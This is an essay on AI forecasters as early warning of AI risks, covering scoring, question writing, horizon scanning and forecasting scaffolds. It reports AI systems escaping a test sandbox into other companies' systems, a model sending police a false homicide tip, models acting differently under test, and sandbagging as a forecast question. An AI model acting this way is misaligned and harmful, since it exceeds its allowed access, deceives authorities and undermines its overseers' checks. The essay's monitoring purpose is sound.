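# AI Forecasting as an Early Warning of AI Risks for Governments and the Public

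## What an early warning of AI risk has to do

An early warning system gathers signs of a coming danger, judges how likely the danger is, and tells someone who can still act. Governments have run such systems for storms, epidemics and missile launches for decades, but have built very little for dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). AI forecasters may supply one of the missing parts. These are language models, usually with search and other tools, that give probabilities for future events. On questions whose answers become known within months, the best of them now do about as well as the best human forecasters. What they could add depends on which signs of AI-related danger a government would learn of in time without them, and from whom.

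In the summer of 2026, officials mostly learned of AI incidents late, and from the companies involved. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a security test and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing its test transcripts. In a smaller case, an Anthropic AI sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia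 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

These are only the cases that became public. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told the think tank CNAS (2026) that companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident that harms a third party than one that stays inside their own systems. The incidents officials see may therefore be "the tip of the iceberg".

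Some warnings did come before the harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and companies with early access then warned that it could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). In June an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm the cyberdefences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Both warnings came from people with privileged access to the model or to secret intelligence. A government that wants earlier warnings, or wants to check what such people tell it, needs another source.

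### Three dangers

Misaligned AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Because training rewards behaviour, a model can learn an aim that produces the rewarded behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions. The extreme case is loss of control, which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that models may behave differently under test than in use. Developers therefore hold most of the evidence, and their test results may be misleading.

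Misuse occurs when a person or a state uses a working model to cause harm. According to Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to spy on roughly thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Cyberattacks are common, so analysts have cases to learn from. Biological weapons are a harder problem because, as Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, demonstrable cases of biological misuse are rare and government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about them.

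A seizure of power with AI's help is the least documented of the dangers. In such a seizure, a small group inside a government, an army or an AI company uses AI to take or keep power unlawfully. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and clerks to run the ministries, and could fail when enough of them refused. AI systems that did those people's work would remove this obstacle. A search for malfunctions might find nothing, because the AI could be behaving exactly as its operators wished. The planners would also hide their intentions. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found that analysts can estimate the general likelihood of a coup from risk factors and signs such as troop locations, but struggle to predict the event itself, partly because deceptive people leave little usable data.

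Outside observers can find it hard to tell the dangers apart. Several US banks have said they cannot tell whether an AI agent in an account is rogue or working for the customer (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

### The chain a warning passes through

For a warning to do any good, someone has to think to ask about the risk, and someone has to estimate an answer. The estimate then has to reach an official with the power to act, and that official has to believe it and act before the event.

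Warnings have failed at different stages. An Oman Observer article by Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, describes several cases. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an FBI memo from Phoenix flagged an "inordinate number" of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, and separate intelligence showed that two known Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Nobody connected these reports and asked what they meant. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor had asked the right question, reached the right answer and delivered it, but the launch went ahead. Before the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, several analyses had predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the plant's defences.

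Those cases all come from disasters. Commissions do not write reports about ignored warnings that came to nothing, so the list cannot show how often ignoring a warning is sensible.

Improving forecast accuracy alone helps less than one might hope. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%. A perfect estimate would raise that to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, if the other four steps stayed the same. The 80% is invented, and real steps are not independent (an official who trusts the forecaster also reads the forecast sooner), so these figures are only illustrative.

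The last step depends on timing. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event. Response time is the time needed to verify the warning, decide what to do, and do it. If the response time is longer than the lead time, even an accurate warning comes too late. For example, if a forecast arrives 30 days before a wave of attacks on water utilities, and officials need five days to check it and ten to decide, the utilities have 15 days to install a software fix. In November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote, in the letter that Greig and Smalley report, that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months.

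Earlier warnings are usually less precise. Balakrishnan and colleagues sort existing models for predicting political events by how far ahead they look: scores of a country's general instability reach years ahead, forecasts of an uncertain outcome such as an election reach months, and predictions of where an event will happen reach days to weeks. A vague warning is enough to start measures that help against many threats, such as patching old systems or stockpiling vaccines, but evacuating a building requires a specific one. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that officials who hear of a problem early may conclude that it can wait. One remedy is to set a trigger in advance, meaning a probability or observed sign at which a named body must take a named step. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Where reporting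 laws exist, they mainly help information about incidents reach officials.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast here is a probability attached to a question that will have a definite answer. The question resolves when that answer is known. The headline version of the intelligence agencies' June warning, "months, not years", cannot resolve because it has no date, probability or test of what counts. A usable question might be whether an AI developer will publicly report, before 30 June 2027, that one of its models entered an outside organisation's systems without permission.

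Forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened before. If developers had made such reports in six of the past twenty-four months, a first guess for any one month would be 25%, and the forecaster would then adjust it for what has changed. But this base rate counts disclosures, and if companies keep most incidents to themselves, as Greenblatt suspects, it is a poor measure of how often incidents happen.

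It takes many forecasts to judge the person or program that made them, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That is reasonable if a precaution costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would prevent and the forecaster is well calibrated. If events the forecaster rates at 5% happen only once in 200 times, officials who rely on those forecasts will accept costs ten times too high.

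The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

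Because the score squares the forecast's error, honest forecasts do best on average. If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p scores on average (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 100% scores 0.20.

An early warning has to separate likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not ensure. Suppose 10 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but gives the government no help in telling which ten will happen. Another forecaster puts 50% on sixteen events, eight of which happen, and 2% on the other 84, two of which happen. This forecaster has a better score, about 0.06, and gives officials sixteen events to focus on.

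The Brier score works poorly for the rare catastrophes that people fear most. If one of 100 possible catastrophes happens, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who gave each a 0% chance scores 0.0100. The scores are nearly identical, though only the first forecaster gave any reason to prepare.

AI forecasters are compared with two established sources of probabilities, superforecasters and prediction markets. Superforecasters are people whose measured records are among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues coined the word for the top 2% of volunteers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 7 cents can then be read as a probability of about 7%, because a trader who believes the true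 chance is 12% can expect to gain 5 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up.

### What people have proposed

The fullest plan for AI-assisted warning is an April 2025 report by Balakrishnan and colleagues, published jointly by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, and a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The proposed system would be used to watch for wars, coups and changes of leadership abroad, especially in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Intelligence analysts would weigh its output with their other evidence and then warn policymakers.

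The plan has three phases. Agencies would first collect and standardise data on the conditions and triggers of conflict, ideally from tens of thousands of events. Government and industry would then build many separate models, some using open data about whole regions and others using secret data about particular groups, and analysts would compare the results. One suggested test is whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or 9/11 from what analysts knew at the time, but this would not work for a language model whose training data covers those events. The third phase would be a single simulation, run thousands of times to see how conflicts might break out. The estimated running costs are $10–60 million a year for the first phase, $240–460 million for the second and $80–120 million for the third, but these figures are based on a 2019 budget analysis of new military space organisations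 and are very rough.

In April 2025 the three researchers judged that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, but it isn't clear that working out what one leader intends has become any easier.

Easterly's August 2026 proposal in the Oman Observer would have technical leaders from the main US laboratories meet the government's top intelligence and security officials every week. They would review AI incidents, near misses and newly found capabilities, including intelligence on foreign developers. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signals is, and what to do now if it were true. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order more testing, convene an emergency response and take the most serious risks to the president. The proposal involves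 no forecasting system, but its strength is that a named person has to decide what to do.

Hersman wants an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange warnings and classified information on misuse, beginning with biological risks. Legal firewalls would stop agencies from using what companies share to punish them. An older memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed a clearinghouse in the Commerce Department to take in reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond. The clearinghouse would cost about $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports. The proposal relied on reporting requirements in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

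The Institute for Security and Technology tracks seven indicators of loss of control, including scheming, deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 (nothing observed) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised). Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 begins with isolated incidents in real use. The July 2026 intrusions began in tests but reached the systems of real organisations, so it is unclear which level applies.

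The United States now has a possible recipient for early warnings of AI risk. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force that reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force does not include CISA, the agency that works with operators of power and water systems (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The task force's announced job is to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead, and the announcement gave it no warning role.

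The joint American and British plan would produce forecasts, but about conflict abroad rather than AI risks. The plans that monitor AI collect reports and write assessments, but none includes probabilities that anyone could later score. They also send warnings mainly to the executive branch and its security agencies. That works if the threat is a rogue model or a foreign hacker. But if people inside the executive were trying to seize power, the warning would go to the plotters or their colleagues, so it would need another recipient, such as a legislature, the courts or the public.

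## Choosing what to watch and which questions to ask

An AI forecaster gives probabilities only for the questions it receives. In June 2026, a good one might have given a sensible probability that models under test at an AI company would break out and enter another company's systems by August, but only if somebody had thought to ask. OpenAI called the July breach of Hugging Face unprecedented, and the consultancy Forrester agreed. Interos' *The Evolution of AI Risk* reports that Hugging Face, before OpenAI came forward, had said the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario the industry "has been forecasting". Both descriptions are fair, because many people expected AI agents to attack companies, but presumably far fewer expected the agents to come from a leading laboratory's own security test.

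Accuracy measures such as the Brier score average over only the questions that somebody asked, so a forecaster could have an excellent score and still miss every important event of the year. Asking about everything wouldn't solve this, because officials have time to follow only a few forecasts, even though AI has made it easy to produce many.

### What an answer is worth

A question is worth an official's time if the answer could change what the official does. Suppose a water regulator fears a wave of AI-run attacks on utilities in the coming year. The regulator puts the chance at 5% and will order emergency software fixes if it passes 10%, because the fixes cost a tenth of the damage they would prevent. Staff could watch for any of these signs (all the numbers are invented):

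| Sign | Chance that it appears | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into one utility | 20% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Hackers' forums discuss utilities more often | 20% | 6% | 4.75% |
| A trial shows that current models can run such an attack unaided | 50% | 9% | 1% |

In each row, the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, average to today's 5%. For the break-in, 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. If the average were different, the regulator's beliefs would be inconsistent, so this calculation is a useful check on any forecaster who supplies such numbers.

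Only the break-in can lead to action. Suppose the attacks would do $1 billion of damage, and the fixes cost $100 million and work completely. A regulator who watches nothing does nothing, and expects to lose 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. A regulator who watches for the break-in spends $100 million in the 20% of cases where it happens. In the other 80%, the remaining 2.5% risk of attacks means an expected loss of $25 million. The average cost is 0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $25 million, or $40 million. Watching is therefore worth up to $10 million if there is still time to install the fixes after the first break-in, but nothing if the other utilities are breached in the same week.

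Talk on hackers' forums could raise the estimate to 6% at most, so it can't change the decision by itself. Four signs of that strength, each providing independent evidence, would together raise the estimate to about 10.2%, but all four would appear only about once in 600 times.

The regulator would do nothing whatever the trial found, even though the result would move the estimate a long way in either direction. Another official, who has a cheaper precaution and would act at 8%, should fund the trial. Ranking questions therefore requires knowing who will use the answers and at what probability they would act.

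### Signs that experts pick

One way to find warning signs is to work backwards from the feared event. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a version of this method named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. Organisers first ask experts from different fields for milestones on the way to the event, and ask each expert only about what they know well. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines still lack. Overcoming each of these limits becomes a milestone.

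The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck that blocks something important. In a graph for the attacks on water utilities, "a model works for a week without help" might have arrows to finding software flaws, moving between networks and hiding traces of the attack, so it would deserve more attention than any of those three.

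Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype, and they drew their two example graphs themselves, without convening the experts. In one example, on manipulating voters, they suggested that progress in sentiment analysis (software that judges the mood of a text) might be a warning sign of more engaging social media bots. General-purpose language models have since absorbed that task, so a regulator who watched only sentiment analysis research would have missed how capable bots arrived. An expert graph is only as good as the experts' guess about how the technology will develop. It also contains no probabilities, although Cremer and Whittlestone suggest putting the warning signs on prediction platforms to get them.

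Experts' choice of signs is also changing. In 22 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. Two people named AI companies keeping their best models internal to gain an edge in research. This is hard to watch for, because outsiders would see only that a company had released nothing.

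In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, tried to measure how useful each sign is. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. They first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift this estimate a good deal. These events usually followed one another at dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with a probability of the final outcome attached to each branch. Interviewees knew they would get $1,000 if a question from their interview was among the most valuable.

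The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, meaning how much its answer is expected to change a forecaster's belief. A question scores low if the event would greatly change forecasters' beliefs but almost certainly won't happen.

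The researchers compared the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times more informative on average (p = .025; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times more informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The interview questions were also more often about concrete harms from AI (20%, compared with 7% on the platforms).

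Even the best questions would settle little of the forecasters' uncertainty, so the ninefold difference matters less than it sounds. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would settle only about 6% of it, and the best platform question would settle 0.28%. Platform users pick questions that interest them, and nobody chose the ten platform questions for what they reveal about extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, and they made some of the ratings in under a minute. They were also predicting how they would change their minds, and no one can check those predictions before the questions start to resolve in 2030.

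The bigger problem for a government is that the measure covers how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, but not whether it would change an official's decision. By a rough equivalent based on the Brier score, the trial in the table above would remove about 3.4% of the regulator's uncertainty, nearly as much as the institute's second-best question, yet none of its possible results would change the decision.

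The measure also leaves out lead time. Of the leading questions, the second-best is the closest to an AI-enabled seizure of power. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. A yes would be a valuable warning to other countries, but it would come very late for the country concerned.

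A reader raised another difficulty when the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study online. The experts' numbers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if a warning shot (an alarming but limited incident) occurred than if none did. The reader pointed out that a warning shot might also lower the risk by frightening leaders into acting. Both can be true, because the incident is evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought and also has effects of its own. A question about the chance of disaster given a sign therefore has to specify whether to include the response that the sign provokes. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so their numbers measure how strongly a sign indicates danger, and officials should not use them to compare policies.

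The method also takes a lot of people's time. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of the question writing and filtering.

### Questions that machines write

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has since automated the whole process of writing and resolving forecasting questions about current affairs. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's pipeline of language-model agents that search the web. Its purpose is to produce large numbers of questions for testing AI forecasters.

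1. A program collects seed texts, which tie the questions to real events. The team used 2,500: 2,000 news articles from two databases of world news and 500 written justifications of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models proposed topics that were repetitive or too broad.
2. An agent reads each seed, searches the web and drafts between one and seven rough questions. The search prevents mistakes such as asking whether a space mission will fly by December after its managers have already moved it to the following year.
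3. A second agent refines each draft by adding dates and precise resolution criteria. At this point the team had 14,073 questions.
4. Further agents verify them. One grades overall quality, one looks for ambiguity and one judges whether an agent will later be able to find the answer. A question needs the top mark from all three. A fourth agent makes a quick forecast, which exposes trivial questions. The team had planned to drop anything below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that it kept them.
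5. A program groups similar questions, and a language model removes the duplicates.

The pipeline kept 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts. All were written within a week in autumn 2025 and due to resolve by the end of that year. The questions included whether a NATO country would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory and how many measles cases the US would report.

Agents also resolved the questions. Three copies of one model looked up each answer, and a different model settled the 131 questions where they disagreed. Checking by hand takes about 13 minutes per question, so a person would have needed about 325 hours for the full set.

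To measure the errors, an expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 questions picked at random. Three had no valid answer, and the agents had resolved four incorrectly, reversing two outcomes and failing to throw out two questions. Bosse and colleagues put the rates at 3.9% for faulty questions and 4.9% for wrong resolutions, slightly above the raw counts because their statistical method in effect adds one imaginary good case and one imaginary bad case to the sample. Because the sample is small, the true rate of faulty questions could be from 1.1% to 8.4%.

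On Metaculus, a large platform where people write the questions, about 8% have to be thrown out. The comparison slightly favors the automated pipeline, because it discards any question whose answer might be hard to find, while people often ask such questions because they matter. When outside forecasters read 149 of the pipeline's questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or flawed and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

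The wrong resolutions matter more for AI risk than the 4.9% figure suggests, because agents did worst on events that might have happened without much publicity. When they searched and found nothing, they answered no. That is sound reasoning about a US attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but it can fail badly for AI incidents. Suppose someone had asked whether an AI system would send a false crime report to a police force before the end of August 2026. An agent checking in September would have answered no, because Anthropic didn't tell the Philadelphia police about the July tip until October. Anyone who scores forecasts of AI incidents should wait some months before resolving the questions, and reopen them if a late disclosure arrives.

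None of the twelve topics in the finished set was AI, because the questions took their subjects from the seeds, which came mostly from general news. In 2026 a member of the FutureSearch team adapted the pipeline to AI strategy by replacing the news articles with twelve broad questions, including whether AI will lead to extreme concentration of power and wealth and whether early superintelligent systems will be aligned. Language models broke each one into narrower questions and then into questions that could be resolved. The team member picked the best three for each broad question, 36 in all, had a model split each into ten research tasks, and produced forecasts for five of the 36.

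Some of the resulting questions were good, such as whether a leading Western AI company would confirm by the end of 2027 that a model had deliberately underperformed without being told to. The experimenter gave informal marks out of 10, where 10 meant ready to use and 5 meant it needed a lot of custom engineering. Finding important questions about the future got 9, breaking a forecast into research tasks 7.5, doing that research 7, and finding forecastable stand-ins for broad questions and making the forecast 6.5 each.

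These are one person's impressions of a hand-picked sample, and that person works for a company that sells such tools and was seeking grants to continue. The faults are more informative than the marks. The model often wrote questions about outdated AI systems, or about benchmarks on which current systems already score near the maximum. It added needless conditions, such as requiring a result to come from a major laboratory or from the team behind one particular paper. It also set many resolution dates too soon for the answer to be interesting. Language models learn from text that is months or years old, so they tend to be out of date, especially on AI. A further automated step corrected these faults before forecasting began. Any such system for AI risk should include that step from the start, with a current list of models and benchmarks.

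Nobody has settled how strictly to require that questions have clear-cut outcomes. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) notes that the most informative targets in AI are often complex and therefore hard to resolve. It points to resolution councils, panels that decide how a difficult question came out. A warning system probably needs both thousands of machine-checked questions, to show whether its forecasters are accurate, and a few dozen important questions judged by a panel.

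### Noticing what nobody asked about

All of these methods require a person or a model to first identify the right risk. Horizon scanning instead continuously searches news, research and data for developments that nobody has yet asked about. Sentinel, a small non-profit team, does this every week for global catastrophes. Software goes through millions of news items, language models make a first selection, and human forecasters discuss what remains and assign probabilities to it.

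The group's first system searched the news for a set of keywords, passed the results to a language model and emailed the forecasters when the model classified something as urgent. According to Sentinel, the team had warning of Iran's strikes on Israel a week ahead and again the day before. By November 2025 the software also covered Twitter and Reddit, using a cheap model to filter posts and a more expensive one to review what was left. Five part-time forecasters cost about $85,000 a year, out of a total budget of around $300,000, according to rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*. By comparison, the proposed Commerce Department clearinghouse would cost $8 million a year.

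In April 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos and while banks and governments were examining the danger, the team asked how likely a very costly cyberattack was. Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that the forecasters put a 14% chance on a cyberattack or campaign causing more than $15 billion of damage by 20 April 2027, with individual estimates from 5% to 25%. They cited three email worms of the early 2000s that had passed that mark. If those were the only cases in about 25 years, the base rate is 12% a year, so the forecasters either added little for Mythos or started from a lower figure because nothing so costly had happened since. The brief also gave a 1.6% chance that a cyberattack would send US share prices down by 27% within ten trading days.

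These questions have dates and numbers, but working quickly makes other parts of the forecasts less precise. When a reader asked for a stricter definition of superintelligence, Sentinel replied that a weekly had little reason to "sweat the operationalization much". The reader answered that their own expected date could be a few years or a few centuries away, depending on the definition. The five forecasters' median dates ran from 2030 to 2050, and some of that spread may come from disagreement about what the word means. The team also had to strike out a summary date that was eight years off, and a reader noticed that it had printed 43% as 13%. This is a reasonable trade for noticing things early, as long as someone rewrites a question precisely before an official relies on it.

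Sentinel's overall Brier score is 0.178, better than the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%. The group's leaders admit that it is unclear what else to compare it with, since they do not select their questions for difficulty. The weakest part is the response to warnings. In its list of members, Sentinel describes its emergency response team as "somewhat inactive", and it was looking for someone to lead the team. Its early notice before the Iranian strikes led to no action.

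Adding scanners does not always add evidence, because they may repeat each other's reports. X-Risk Daily, an automatically generated digest, draws on dozens of sources, including Sentinel. A program that reads both may count the same report twice, so a scanner has to trace each item back to its original source.

Incident databases are a slower way to anticipate change. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm or near-harm from AI. One forecasting project fitted a statistical model to these records and predicted that the yearly number of recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, with the fastest growth in misuse, misinformation and system failures. The model assumes that the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, apart from a speed-up around 2021. The forecast implies growth of roughly 43% to 62% a year. In a test on 2022 to 2024 using only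 earlier data, the model did not beat a simple extension of the recent average in every year, but it did much better than that baseline in 2024, when reports surged.

The model predicts the number of reports, which can triple because companies disclose more, even if the danger hasn't changed. One person compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so that volunteer's habits could shape the trend. Automated collection avoids this problem but has others. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to label news articles. One entry, OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026), combines agents that cheated on tests and took over systems with a warning from more than 100 technology companies about cyberattacks. A count of such entries mixes events with reactions to them. Forecast totals can help a regulator decide how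 many investigators to hire, but they don't warn of new kinds of incidents, because the model only divides the total among existing categories.

It would help to know what share of the important AI events of 2026 somebody had asked about in advance, but nobody seems to have counted. The Hugging Face breach shows why counting is hard. One of the institute's questions, published in August 2024, described AI systems that infiltrate key systems and engage in hacking. It resolves yes only if the developers have to try to disable or destroy the AI, so the breach may not qualify. Sentinel's question in April was about the damage from cyberattacks, whoever carried them out. If loosely related questions count, people had asked about the breach two years ahead, but perhaps nobody had asked about a developer's own model escaping a test.

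The false homicide tip is a different sort of miss. Asking whether an AI would write to the Philadelphia police about a murder would have been pointless, but forecasters could have asked whether an AI agent would give false information to any public authority. That broader question would have covered the tip, and a forecaster could have found some base rate for such cases.

A warning office could do this count itself. Every quarter, a panel that had not seen the office's questions would list the ten most serious AI events, and staff would check how many of them the open questions had covered. Forecasters could also predict the next quarter's figure. If it stayed around three in ten, officials would know that a set of low probabilities should give them little reassurance, because the questions were missing most of the serious events.

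## How an AI system produces a forecast

A language model on its own makes a poor early warning system because it has no information about events after its training text ends. For example, a model whose training text ends in spring 2026 has no information about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. AI forecasters address this with a scaffold, a program that has the model search for information, split the question into parts, forecast several times and combine the results.

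Cassi, a forecasting company, has described its scaffold in outline. The system is one of the strongest on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, pass on the company's own account:

1. The system writes sub-questions and search queries.
2. Tavily, an outside search service, retrieves current pages.
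3. The system filters the pages for relevance and recency.
4. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, make forecasts.
5. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
6. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its forecast with the market price. When the two differ a lot, a model gets a chance to revise.

Step 6 improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but most questions about AI risk have no market to consult. By July 2026 Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

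Elaborate designs are not obviously better than simple ones. Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. This system tied with Cassi in the ranking that Bastani and colleagues describe.

### Gathering the evidence

The water regulator from the previous section might ask whether AI agents will interrupt service at ten or more US water utilities before the end of 2027. Searching for those words would mostly return articles repeating the worry. A scaffold of Cassi's kind would break the question into factual ones, such as whether current models can run such an attack unaided, how many utilities have old control software, and how long past attackers took to move from one utility to the next.

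The way a program searches makes a large difference to its forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested two search methods for a system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In the simpler method, the model writes three queries at the start and forecasts from the results. In the adaptive method, it reads each result before choosing the next search. On ForecastBench questions, the system's Brier score was 0.1230 with no search, 0.1217 with the weaker of two search services and fixed queries, and 0.1140 with the better service and adaptive search. They also ran the system on prediction-market questions that were still open. On the 64 that closed in time to score, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

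Makers of forecasting programs told the platform Metaculus that their bots sometimes mistake an open question for one that has already resolved, and then submit a near-certain forecast. Metaculus (2026) recommends explicitly checking for this error. Filtering for recent sources helps, but it can remove the old reports that a forecaster needs to count past cases, so a scaffold should probably search for history separately.

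An AI system needs little time or money to produce a forecast. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried a forecaster made by FutureSearch and described the trial in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes the program had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, having cited 212 sources and used $8 of credits. Its main reason was that halving the rate would require several difficult steps, from finding a treatment for more than 200 viruses to persuading people to use it for a mild illness.

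A rival program from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score the answers until 2040, and forecasters who read the same public sources can make the same mistake.

### From a base rate to a probability

After gathering evidence, the program needs a base rate that it can adjust. Suppose ten years of records show no AI-run wave of attacks on water utilities. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary year with a wave and one without, which gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. That figure is weak evidence about 2027, because for most of those ten years no model could have run such an attack. One run of the program might therefore start from ordinary ransomware attacks and another from laboratory demonstrations, and their forecasts could differ widely.

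Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, published a step-by-step record of such an adjustment. The question was whether WorldAtlas, a geography website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. At each step the program had to write down a probability, the evidence on both sides and what it still did not know. One run went as follows:

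| Step | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | No information |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail; base rate below 1% |
| 2 | 65% | Trump had signed the order and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–9 | 65% | More searches, none of them decisive |
| 10 | 28% | The site uses fixed map images, which take years to update |

The site did not make the change in time. No new search result caused the last drop in the model's forecast. The model had already found signs that the maps were fixed images, but it connected them only when it had to give a final answer. The other four runs did not make this connection, and the average forecast of all five was 57%.

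Murphy also tried to make the adjustment more rigorous. A model rated how typical each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and Bayes' rule turned the ratings into a probability. On 80 questions, every version of this method did worse than having the model judge the evidence as a whole.

### Combining several forecasts

Since runs differ so much, most good systems make several and combine them. Averaging can reduce error. For example, a forecaster who says 0% or 100% at random has an average Brier score of 0.5, while one who always says 50%, the average of the two, scores 0.25. Alur and colleagues found that accuracy improved sharply between one run and five but only modestly from five to fifteen, and they settled on ten.

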